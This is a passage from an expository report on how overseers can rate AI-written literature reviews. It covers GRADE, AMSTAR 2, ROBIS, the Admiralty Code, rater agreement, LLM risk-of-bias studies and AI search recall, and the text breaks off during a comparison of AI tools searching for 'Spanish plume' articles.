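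Raters lower the rating for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The interval for falls, 39 to 79 fewer, doesn't cross the threshold of 20. If older people cared only about reductions of 50 or more, the interval would cross the threshold, and the rating would drop to moderate with no change in the evidence. Raters also distrust very large effects from small samples, but a 20% reduction in risk isn't large enough to raise that concern.

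Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors leave unfavourable results unpublished. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 remained unpublished and 11 appeared in print as positive. Raters can plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be, but this works best with at least ten studies. With fewer, they mainly check whether the studies are all small and mostly industry-funded. If public money paid for the falls trials and nothing else looks suspicious, the review keeps its high rating.

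Each rating has matching language. High certainty justifies "has an important benefit", moderate certainty "likely has" and low certainty "may have". At very low certainty, raters write that they are very uncertain. An overseer can also work backward from a claim's wording to the rating it requires. If an AI-written report states flatly that the supplement prevents falls, the evidence should merit a high rating.

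Raters can also raise the rating of well-run non-randomised studies. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can raise it by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 by two, because hidden differences between groups seldom explain effects that large. Studies of sudden infant death found that babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of dying, which would justify one level. If the falls figures came from people who chose whether to take the supplement, the risk ratio of 0.80 would leave the rating low. An effect that grows with the dose can also raise the rating, though such patterns can mislead. Several studies once linked drinking more coffee to more pancreatic cancer, but only because people who drank more coffee also smoked more.

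### Grading the faulty reviews

The faulty versions of the falls review fare very differently under these rules.

| What is wrong | GRADE domain that covers it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could tell the pills apart | Risk of bias | Moderate |
| A large trial is missing | None until somebody finds the trial | High |
| Three trials have their columns swapped | None | High |
| Only people with a deficiency took part | Indirectness | Moderate or low |

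In the version with the fishy pills, all six trials are at high risk of bias, and the likely bias favours the supplement. Lowering the rating by one level still leaves the conclusion that the supplement "likely" has an important benefit. That seems generous, since forgotten stumbles might explain the whole difference.

In the version where everyone had a deficiency, the rating falls only because the question is about all people over 70. If the question were about people with the deficiency, the same six trials would get a high rating. A GRADE rating therefore describes how well a body of evidence answers a particular question.

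Raters would miss the swapped columns because they work from the figures the reviewers extracted. None of the five domains involves comparing those figures with the original papers.

They would miss the seventh trial as well, because overlooking a published trial is not publication bias. Once somebody adds the trial, the conclusion depends on how the results are pooled. Adding up all the participants, as before, gives 7.5 fewer people falling per 1,000, with an interval from 19 fewer to 4 more. Raters would then conclude that the supplement makes little or no difference, probably at moderate certainty because the large trial disagrees with the other six. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, gives the small trials more weight. It puts the reduction at about 48 per 1,000, with an interval from 12 to 80 fewer. Raters would then conclude that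 the supplement "may" have an important benefit, at low certainty because the trials disagree and the interval crosses 20.

Of GRADE's five domains, only risk of bias corresponds closely to source quality. Publication bias belongs with selection, although it concerns studies that were never published rather than studies that a reviewer overlooked. The other three domains are closer to inferential quality. Indirectness concerns whether findings about the people studied apply to the people in the question, while inconsistency and imprecision affect how strongly the combined findings support a conclusion. None of the domains covers citation fidelity.

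If an overseer uses the GRADE rating as a mark for the sources and then criticises the reasoning for generalising from people with a deficiency, they penalise the review twice for one fault. Medical raters face the same problem on a smaller scale. Guyatt and colleagues warn that some risk-of-bias checklists contain items that belong under indirectness or imprecision, so raters may count them twice. The overseer can avoid this by judging the sources on GRADE's risk-of-bias domain alone and using the other domains as prompts for judging selection and inference.

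### Rating how a review was carried out

Swapped columns and missing trials are reviewers' mistakes, and two other tools rate how well reviewers did their work. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) provides 16 questions for reviews of medical treatments. The table groups them by subject. Asterisks mark the seven critical items, as listed in *Telenursing as an Effective Ally for Improving Patient Outcomes in Diabetes?*, a review of reviews that used the tool.

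| Subject | What the reviewers should have done |
|---|---|
| Planning | 1. Framed the question and inclusion criteria by population, intervention, comparison and outcome; 2*. Set the methods in advance; 3. Explained their choice of study designs |
| Search and selection | 4*. Searched comprehensively; 5. Had two people select studies; 7*. Listed excluded studies with reasons |
| Data | 6. Had two people extract the data; 8. Described the included studies in detail |
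| Study quality | 9*. Assessed risk of bias properly; 10. Reported who funded the studies |
| Synthesis | 11*. Used suitable statistical methods; 12. Examined how risk of bias affected the combined result; 13*. Allowed for risk of bias when interpreting the results; 14. Explained differences between results; 15*. Investigated publication bias |
| Interests | 16. Reported their own conflicts of interest |

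Confidence in a review depends on how many weaknesses the answers reveal and how serious they are, not on a total score. A review with no critical weakness and at most one minor weakness is rated high confidence, and more minor weaknesses lower the rating to moderate. One critical weakness makes confidence low, and more than one makes it critically low, as *The Effectiveness of Preventative Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Problems* explains.

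AI-written reports do badly under these rules. Shea and colleagues want raters to answer "no" when a review gives no information on an item. A report without a protocol or a list of excluded studies therefore has two critical weaknesses and is rated critically low confidence, even if everything in it is correct. This is partly fair, because the reader can't tell what the agent left out. But if most AI-written reports end up in the bottom category, the rating can't help an overseer choose between them. The items that require two people also need rethinking, since two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

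*ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) covers similar topics in three phases. Raters can first check whether the review's question matches their own. They then look for problems in the eligibility criteria, the search for and selection of studies, data collection and study appraisal, and the synthesis. Finally, they judge the risk of bias in the review as a whole, including whether its conclusions take account of any problems they found.

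Whiting and colleagues point out that a review can have a low risk of bias even if every study in it has a high one, as long as the reviewers assessed the studies properly and accounted for their flaws. This is close to separating source quality from inferential quality. If the fishy-pill review had concluded that the trials recorded fewer falls but were too biased to trust, it could have passed ROBIS despite its poor sources. But the separation is not complete. Whiting and colleagues tell raters to take the four areas of the second phase in order and not to treat them as stand-alone units because, for instance, the right search depends on the question.

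### How far human raters agree

A rating is of limited use if another competent rater would have given a different one. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews. The table gives kappa where they could calculate it. Where one rater gave the same answer throughout, they reported the percentage of ratings that matched.

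| | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendon tears | Hip fracture pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Raters agreed most on consistency, where they relied heavily on I² and treated results as consistent below 20% and inconsistent above 50%. They agreed poorly on precision because many comparisons had no pooled estimate and many outcomes had no accepted threshold for an important effect. Agreement seems to have depended on having a simple rule, but such a rule can produce wrong ratings. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* lists over-reliance on I² among the problems that lead GRADE users to inappropriate ratings.

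The perfect scores for directness are of limited use because Hartling and colleagues considered only whether the studies measured the final health outcome and compared the treatments head to head. They did not consider whether the patients resembled the people in the question, so the scores don't show how well raters would agree on a problem like the deficiency in the falls review.

Some recent agreement figures are better. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer's kappa with three colleagues averaged 0.75 for GRADE, with a range of 0.5 to 1, and 0.92 for AMSTAR 2. These figures come from one team working on one review.

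Whiting and colleagues had agreement figures for ROBIS from one pair of raters, who agreed on 26 of 40 judgments and disagreed most about the synthesis. The raters agreed on 18 of 20 judgments for Cochrane reviews, which follow a strict format and describe their methods in detail, but on only eight of 20 for other reviews, partly because the raters handled missing information differently. AI-written reports that give little detail about their methods would probably be hard to rate for the same reason.

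### AI systems as raters

Researchers have mostly tested AI on risk of bias. The usual tools are Cochrane's original RoB 1 and its 2019 successor, RoB 2, in which raters answer detailed questions and follow algorithms to a verdict. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) gave four models from early 2025 the full text of 200 trials and compared their verdicts with those in published reviews. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 for Gemini Flash 2.0 to 0.39 for DeepSeek v3 on RoB 1, and from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.13 for Gemini on RoB 2.

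Human disagreement could explain much of the poor result on RoB 2. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained reviewers using that tool typically agree with each other at a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20, and the confidence intervals of all four models include 0.15. As a rough estimate, if kappa behaved like a correlation and two equally good reviewers made independent errors, an agreement of 0.20 between them would imply an agreement of about √0.20, or 0.45, between each reviewer and the truth. Even a perfect rater would then score only about 0.45 against either reviewer's verdicts.

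Another comparison supports this. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared the models' RoB 2 verdicts with those in Cochrane reviews and those of a separate set of reviewers. On selective reporting, the models matched 74% of the Cochrane verdicts and 94% of the separate reviewers' verdicts.

The models had faults too. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, all four tended to find more bias than the human reviewers did on RoB 2, and random human error would not explain why they all differed in the same direction. On RoB 1, even the best model fell below the level usually reported for trained reviewers. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, kappa between a model's two sets of answers was only 0.34 to 0.52.

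*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a far better result, with an automated system called otto-SR scoring 0.98 on RoB 2. The two results are not directly comparable. The otto-SR team used a different measure of agreement, Gwet's AC2, which can be high when most verdicts fall into one category. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini's verdicts on RoB 2 had a kappa of 0.13 but an AC2 of 0.45. The otto-SR team also had people re-examine the published verdicts before using them as the reference, which should have removed some human errors. Even with these differences, otto-SR may simply be better.

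AI raters do best on concrete questions. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* reports a kappa of 0.91 for a model that answered 27 yes-or-no questions about the methods of systematic reviews. Judging research design is harder, even for later models. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 1,423 articles. Their agreement with people ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, depending on which aspect of the research they rated. It was generally lowest for sampling, evidence of validity and data analysis.

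*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compares how three models from late 2025 and human experts rated research abstracts. The models agreed well with each other but only moderately with the experts, and did much worse on subjective criteria. An overseer who asks a second model to confirm the first one's rating may therefore learn less than their agreement suggests. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these results may understate what current systems can do.

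Fewer researchers have tried to automate complete GRADE ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a semi-automated tool that its developers tested on 115 Cochrane reviews. It gave the same rating as the human reviewers 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, equal to the higher of the two overall kappas that Hartling and colleagues found between people. Its accuracy was 97% on imprecision, which it judged only by the number of participants, but 73% on risk of bias. Counting participants is easy to automate, but it doesn't show whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold that matters to patients, which is the central question in Core GRADE.

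The GRADE working group is developing its own tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe a first version in *AI-enabled GRADE*, which applies fixed decision rules under human oversight, and they are still evaluating it. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) expects people to remain heavily involved and lists decisions they must make for the software, including the question, the minimal important difference for each outcome, the statistical model and the point at which high-risk studies dominate. In the falls review, changing the minimal important difference lowered the rating, and changing the statistical model reversed the conclusion. An automated rating is hard to interpret unless the overseer can see which choices produced it.

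### Whether AI syntheses discount weak studies

An AI system that can grade a study on request may still fail to discount a weak one when it writes a synthesis. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested this on 24 models with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave the models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, or whether the effect was uncertain or there was not enough data. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, matched the Cochrane reviewers on only 62% of the questions.

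The models' accuracy fell steadily as the certainty of the evidence fell, and it also fell when fewer of the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' final answer. Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident and that all of them lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. Accuracy probably fell because Cochrane reviewers often call an effect uncertain when the studies are weak, whereas the models tended to accept what those studies reported.

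The test was somewhat unfair to the models because only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, and the models received just the abstracts of the rest. An abstract may not mention that participants could tell the pills apart. Abstracts usually report sample size, however, so missing text probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. A deep research agent that reads only abstracts or search snippets would have the same handicap.

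Polzak and colleagues did not test retracted studies separately. Retracted studies should be easier to handle than weak ones, because a program can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, while recognising a weak study takes judgment. An overseer can therefore automate the retraction check and spend the time saved examining the methods of the studies that matter most to the conclusion.

The problem also appears outside medicine. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) compared six reviews of research on food systems, written with different amounts of AI assistance. The AI-written text looked well informed at first, but on closer reading it lacked depth and a critical perspective. Lahlou and colleagues thought that better prompts could fix most of the problems, but only if the user knew the field well enough to notice them. Better prompts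 would therefore be little help to an overseer who asked for the review to avoid reading the literature.

### Fields without trials

GRADE depends on a distinction between randomised and non-randomised studies that many fields lack, and other fields have their own checklists. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, a model and human reviewers applied a 26-item checklist to 110 health economics papers. On a four-point scale, kappa for individual items ranged from −0.07, slightly worse than chance, to 0.43. When the researchers reduced the answers to two categories, kappa reached 0.76 on the best item. Simpler questions again produced better agreement but less detail. Lahlou and colleagues note that there is still no standard framework for judging AI-written reviews.

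GRADE's starting levels are the hardest part of the system to apply in machine learning. If researchers run the same questions through two versions of a program that differ in one respect, the experiment resembles a good trial. A comparison of two companies' models is more like an observational study, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. One paper may contain both kinds of comparison, so a rater has to decide which kind supports each claim.

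The reasons for lowering a rating carry over more easily. In Hirsch and colleagues' test of the telephone-game explanation, for example, the share of supported sentences rose when AI-Q's lead agent worked from the original extracts. Only the input changed, so the evidence could start at high certainty.

An AI judge scored the sentences and sometimes disagreed with people, which creates a risk of bias. But if its mistakes were equally common in both conditions, they would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Guyatt and colleagues tell raters not to lower the rating when the likely bias works against the reported effect.

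Imprecision is a bigger problem. If the results in the two conditions are independent, the gain of 5.2 points has a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +16. If five points is an important difference, the interval includes both an important gain and an important loss, and the rating falls two levels to low. Using the same 50 questions in both conditions may make the true interval narrower. Indirectness could lower the rating again for an overseer interested in a commercial agent with a different design. The result supports saying "may help" at most.

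Much of the machine-learning literature consists of preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Raters can still assess a preprint's risk of bias under GRADE if it describes its methods fully. They judge the study's methods, and none of the risk-of-bias items that Guyatt and colleagues list concerns peer review or the journal's reputation.

The lack of registration is harder to work around. Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with a regulator, but machine-learning researchers seldom register their experiments in advance. A rater usually can't tell how many failed runs or unfavourable comparisons were never published, and has to rely on Core GRADE's warning signs, which are small studies and sponsors with a stake in the result. A company's tests of its own model often show at least the second sign.

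## Whether people can rate a source and its statement independently

The case for separate judgments depends on people being able to judge a source without letting that judgment affect how they rate what the source reported. Intelligence services have asked for this since the 1940s, when British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code, which NATO still uses. The person who receives a report grades the source and the information separately, then passes both grades to whoever will use the report, often an analyst who had no part in the grading.

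### The Admiralty Code

The code combines a letter and a number. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s (Samet, 1975, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*), and NATO has since changed some of the wording.

| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|
| A. Completely reliable | 1. Confirmed by other sources |
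| B. Usually reliable | 2. Probably true |
| C. Fairly reliable | 3. Possibly true |
| D. Not usually reliable | 4. Doubtfully true |
| E. Unreliable | 5. Improbable |
| F. Reliability cannot be judged | 6. Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's past reports turned out to be true. The number depends on how likely this report is to be true, given the other available information. A new source gets an F, and a report that nobody can compare with anything else gets a 6, but these are not the worst grades.

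An invented example shows why two grades might be useful. An agent whose reports have been right for years writes that a tank brigade has moved to a port, but aerial photographs from the same morning show the brigade in its barracks. That report is graded A5. If a known fabricator sends the same message, but aerial photographs and an intercepted radio order confirm it, the report is graded E1.

If each report got a single middling grade, the analyst wouldn't know what to do next. With the A5, the analyst has a conflict to resolve, since someone may have deceived the agent or the tanks in the photographs may be dummies. With the E1, the analyst can act on the news but shouldn't trust the fabricator's next message. In a research review, a well-run trial that contradicts the rest of the literature is roughly like an A5, and an anonymous blog post that repeats what good trials have shown is roughly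 like an E1.

### What officers wrote on their reports

In 1968 James Baker and two colleagues at a US Army laboratory examined every message that two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports they studied carried both grades, one for the source and one for the statement. Officers left the grades out when they had to write on plain paper instead of the standard form, according to Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*. Of the reports with both grades, 87% had a matching pair, such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for nearly three-quarters.

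The 87% figure overstates how closely the letters and numbers were linked. B and 2 were so common that more than half of the pairs would have matched even if officers had picked the letters and numbers separately at random, at the same overall frequencies. After correcting for chance, the link is still strong, with a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

The number of B2s may have been the bigger problem for analysts, because a grade that most reports share can't help them choose between reports. Most of the reports may have been about equally good, but B2 is also a safe grade for an officer in a hurry, who can give it without fully endorsing a report or casting doubt on it. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence staff didn't have time for the system. Baker's team had given officers flow charts of yes-or-no questions that led to the right grade, but the charts made the officers neither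 faster nor more accurate.

Samet summarises a follow-up in which officers on an intelligence course gave a different grade from their instructors about one time in seven for the source and about half the time for the information. Grading the information may be harder, because the officer has to compare the report with everything else that is known.

### How readers combine the two grades

Samet studied people who receive the grades, in this case 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains were told to assume that the grades were correct, and they backed the report with the better number about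 three-quarters of the time.

They also estimated the chance that an attack would happen if a report with a given code predicted it. These are some of the average estimates.

| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Information 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| Information 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The captains therefore thought an E1 report about twice as likely to be true as an A5. Lowering the letter by two steps had about the same effect as lowering the number by one. These figures are averages, though, and the captains disagreed a lot. Their estimates for E1 ran from 35% to 100%, so two captains could read the same code and reach opposite decisions.

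In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. Each person saw six codes with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be and how likely they would be to use it.

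Both grades mattered by similar amounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect sizes for the letter and the number were 0.51 and 0.48 among analysts, and 0.27 and 0.26 among non-experts. Analysts thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3.

This doesn't fit well with the captains' strong preference for the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the content of the reports could explain it, because Samet's captains had a plausible event to think about and their own participants had only codes. Experience with the code probably doesn't explain it, since the analysts and the non-experts behaved much alike. (Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.)

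The wording of the question also mattered. When analysts rated trustworthiness, they gave more weight to the source's letter rating in all three comparisons, even though the question was about the information. An overseer who asks a colleague whether a claim is "trustworthy" may therefore get an opinion of whoever made it. It seems safer to ask whether the claim is likely to be accurate.

Kelly and colleagues found that the scoring rule in an earlier study by Mandel and colleagues could have made people look less consistent about mixed codes such as A5. The study had seemed to show that these codes confuse people, so that they give a different answer when asked again. The rule tended to give lower error scores to answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. Under a new rule that is slightly harsher on extreme answers, analysts were least consistent about A1 and E5 and most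 consistent about partly matched codes such as A3.

Because each rule could bias the comparison, Kelly and colleagues went back to the earlier data and compared codes that should get similar average ratings. People rated C3 more consistently than E1, but not significantly more consistently than A5. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make people's judgments less stable.

### Confusion or a real correlation

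An officer who grades most reports B2 may be confusing the source's reliability with the report's accuracy, or may be grading both correctly. Reliable sources send more true reports than unreliable ones, so the two grades should often match. Samet points out that when nothing else is known, the reliability of the source is the best estimate of a report's accuracy.

Most of the captains expected a report's two grades to match. In one task, they imagined that a computer fault had erased one of the grades and estimated the chance of each possible value. Ten captains treated all six values as equally likely, in line with the Army manual, which described the two grades as independent. The other 27 thought a matching grade was most likely, which was the better answer if Samet is right about good sources. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

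The manual's instruction could mean that the two grades should be uncorrelated, or that neither grade should be used to decide the other. The Admiralty Code needs only the second kind of independence, in which the letter comes from the source's record and the number from other evidence about the event. The grades may still be correlated, just as patients' heights and weights are correlated because tall people tend to weigh more, even though a nurse measures height with a ruler and weight with scales.

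The code fails when an officer has no other evidence and bases the number on the letter. The report should be a B6, but the officer writes B2, and the analyst then sees two reasons to believe it when there is only one. Kelly and colleagues cite research from 1978 suggesting that raters use the source to judge the information, and not the other way round. Using the information to judge the source can also be legitimate, since a wildly implausible report is some reason to doubt its source.

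To find out how often officers make this mistake, researchers could compare grades with later events. If the number adds information beyond the letter, then among reports from B sources, those graded 2 should prove true more often than those graded 4. The studies described here don't allow this comparison, because Baker's team counted grades from an exercise, and Samet's captains and Kelly's analysts judged codes that had no real events behind them.

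Samet wanted to replace the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, and to keep records of each source's reliability separately. Most of the captains (21 of 37) also favoured a single scale. This would remove the risk of counting the source twice, and it suits someone who only has to decide whether to act. But it loses information that helps in deciding what to do next. The captains gave A5 and E3 almost the same probability (38% and 40%). With A5, good evidence conflicts and another day's investigation may settle the matter, whereas with E3 there is little good evidence.

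### Separate marks for sourcing and argument

A field report usually contains a single statement. Intelligence agencies also have to judge finished analyses, which draw conclusions from many reports and are closer to literature reviews. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the US Congress demanded better standards for such analyses. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which followed in 2007, has nine. Analysts should

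- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- express and explain uncertainty
- distinguish evidence from their own assumptions
- consider alternatives
- show why the analysis matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps.

Sourcing and argument are therefore separate standards. But the sourcing standard concerns how well analysts describe their sources. An analyst who relies on a fabricator and admits it could still do well, so a high mark doesn't mean the sources are good.

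In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people agree when they apply the directive. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities or arts and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training, the raters spent four days scoring 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one about changes from earlier judgments. Most standards had a four-point scale from "poor" to "excellent".

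The researchers measured agreement on the total score with the intra-class correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all 15.

Averaging helps because one rater's quirks partly cancel another's. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

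*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.366 and three raters, the formula gives 0.63, close to the measured figure. It assumes that raters make independent errors, so three copies of one AI model would not count as three raters.

These figures are discouraging for an overseer who works alone. If two people each score a different report, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the report that a large panel would prefer gets the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With three people scoring each report, the figure rises to about 78%. An overseer who scores both reports should do somewhat better than 71%, because their strictness affects both scores. Still, one person's total score is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting a report, and human raters using GRADE often agreed poorly too. Most of Marcoci and colleagues' raters nevertheless said they were "fairly"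 or "somewhat" confident in their assessments.

Dropping bad questions is a cheaper way to improve reliability than hiring more raters. Raters hardly agreed about visual material, and removing that standard raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as adding three more raters would have.

The study also gives some evidence on whether raters judged each standard separately. For each report, Marcoci and colleagues calculated how closely the 15 raters' marks on different standards were correlated. The average Cronbach's alpha was 0.61, which implies a typical correlation of only about 0.16 between any two standards. Because all 15 raters read the same report, differences in report quality can't explain this weak correlation. It must come from the raters, some of whom may have marked generously throughout or let one mark influence another.

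Marcoci and colleagues call an alpha of 0.61 "questionable" because they treated the rubric as a measure of one thing, the quality of reasoning. A low alpha is more encouraging for someone who wants separate marks for sources and argument. It suggests that the raters did not just form one impression of each report and repeat it eight times, though random disagreement would also lower alpha.

In interviews, however, the raters complained that the standards overlapped. One noticed that reports that separated evidence from assumptions very well usually also got a high mark for considering alternatives. Raters also thought the sourcing standard covered several things at once, namely sources, data and methods.

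Others felt that the rubric could reward a report for putting its evidence and assumptions under separate headings, even if it had not separated them well. An AI system can add such headings to any report with almost no effort, so a rubric like this would probably be even easier to satisfy with AI-written text.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three ways agencies judge their analyses: whether the analyses meet the standards, whether their assessments prove accurate and whether they make a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers none of the three perfect. The problems behind the 64 reports came with all the necessary information. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a companion paper, explains that such problems have a standard for evaluating solutions. Researchers could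 therefore test whether reports with high marks also reach better answers, but Marcoci and colleagues left that question for later work.

### From field reports to literature reviews

The overseer of a research review has an advantage over an intelligence analyst. An analyst often can't see how an informant learned something and must rely on the informant's record. A published trial describes its methods, so the overseer can judge a particular finding without knowing the authors' reputation.

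Reasoning is also easier to rate separately from sources than a statement's truth is. The number in the Admiralty Code is a rating of whether a statement is true, and the source's reliability is direct evidence of that. Inferential quality is whether a conclusion would follow if the sources were right, which doesn't depend on whether the trials were well run or fabricated. There is therefore less reason to expect the two marks to match. If an overseer's marks for sources and reasoning matched in 87% of reviews, that would be more suspicious than the same figure for field reports, although an AI agent that chooses poor sources may also reason poorly.

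In other ways the overseer is worse off than someone rating field reports. Events often show within days whether a field report was true, which lets its source build up a record, while the conclusion of a literature review may remain uncertain for years. Confirmation is also harder to assess. Samet asked what "confirmed by other sources" is worth when a few sources back each other up on something highly improbable. The same doubt applies to papers that rely on the same data.

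A review also contains far more statements than a field report, and the officers in Baker's exercise often failed to grade even short messages. An overseer would probably have to limit separate grading of sources and reasoning to the few claims that the conclusion depends on. The results from Marcoci and colleagues suggest having at least three people grade those claims without seeing each other's grades, then averaging their source grades separately from their reasoning grades.

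## Selection: what a synthesis leaves out

An overseer can check every statement in a review and still approve a false conclusion. In the version of the falls review that omits the large seventh trial, checking the citations would only confirm that the other six trials are sound. The overseer would have to look outside the review to find the seventh.

Researchers measure omissions by *recall*, the share of the relevant studies that a search finds. According to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, missing a single study can change a review's conclusion, so only perfect recall guarantees that the conclusion stays the same. But a review of treatment effects may need only a large enough unbiased sample of the studies.

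Recall doesn't measure whether the missing studies matter. In the falls example, an agent that found only three of the original six trials would estimate a reduction of between 5.4 and 6.6 percentage points, whichever three they were, compared with six points from all of them, so its recall of 50% would do little harm. An agent that found six of the seven trials would have a recall of 86%, but its conclusion would be wrong if it missed the large one.

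### Why studies go missing

Some searches miss relevant articles because they use the wrong words. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports a test of AI-written database searches on 81 published reviews. On average, a search found 62% of its target articles, but 35 searches found all of them and 18 found none. A better prompt for breaking the question into its parts raised the average to 87% and left only three searches that found none. People choose bad terms too. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* reports that the published searches for nine reviews found 85% of the articles those reviews included. One search missed 14 of 51, although the databases contained all 14.

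Bad search terms are especially dangerous when a review claims that no research exists. *PARIS* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that collected 123 papers on AI-assisted reviewing, none of which covered removing duplicate records. Its developers knew that tools for this exist, so they blamed the system's queries. A reader who didn't know about those tools could have mistaken the omission for a gap in the literature.

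An agent may also find a paper but be unable to open it. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that recovered five of the seven studies in a human-written analysis. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't get the full text of the other. New search terms might find the missed study, but somebody would have to supply the PDF of the other one.

Ranking also causes omissions, because agents and people usually read only the top of a long list of results. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow* reports that Google Scholar did not place a known, relevant thesis in its first 300 results, even though the thesis matched all the search words. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found a similar problem with Elicit, an AI research assistant that screened only the 500 papers it ranked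 as most relevant. Of 91 relevant publications that Elicit never surfaced, 76 were in the index it searched, and 51 of those were free to read, so paywalls can't explain why it missed them.

Agents also drop studies they have found. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI systems look for the studies behind published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically. The pool of candidate studies contained 91.7% of the studies the human reviewers had used, but the final reports listed only 48% to 51%. Such losses do the most damage when they favour one side, and the DeepTRACE audit found that AI search tools often gave one-sided answers to debate questions.

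Finally, because of publication bias, some trials are missing from the published literature altogether, though a trial register may show that they took place.

### The Spanish plume experiment

Researchers can count omissions exactly only if they know the full extent of the literature. The meteorologist David Schultz and colleagues had already gathered the literature on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, for a 2025 review. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase, and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles published between 1968 and 2023. Eighteen discussed the plume in substance, and 84 mentioned it in passing.

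For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues gave five AI tools the same prompt in July and August 2026. The prompt named the four databases, asked for as many articles containing the phrase as possible and required evidence that each one did. The researchers counted an article only if the tool named it. They also tested the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. Each searched once with the browser's cookies cleared and once after the lead author had signed in to the University of Manchester's library.

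| Tool | Model | Articles found | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | – |
| All five together | | 57 | – |

None of the five tools named the other 45 articles. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so the 19 it left unnamed may include some of the 45.

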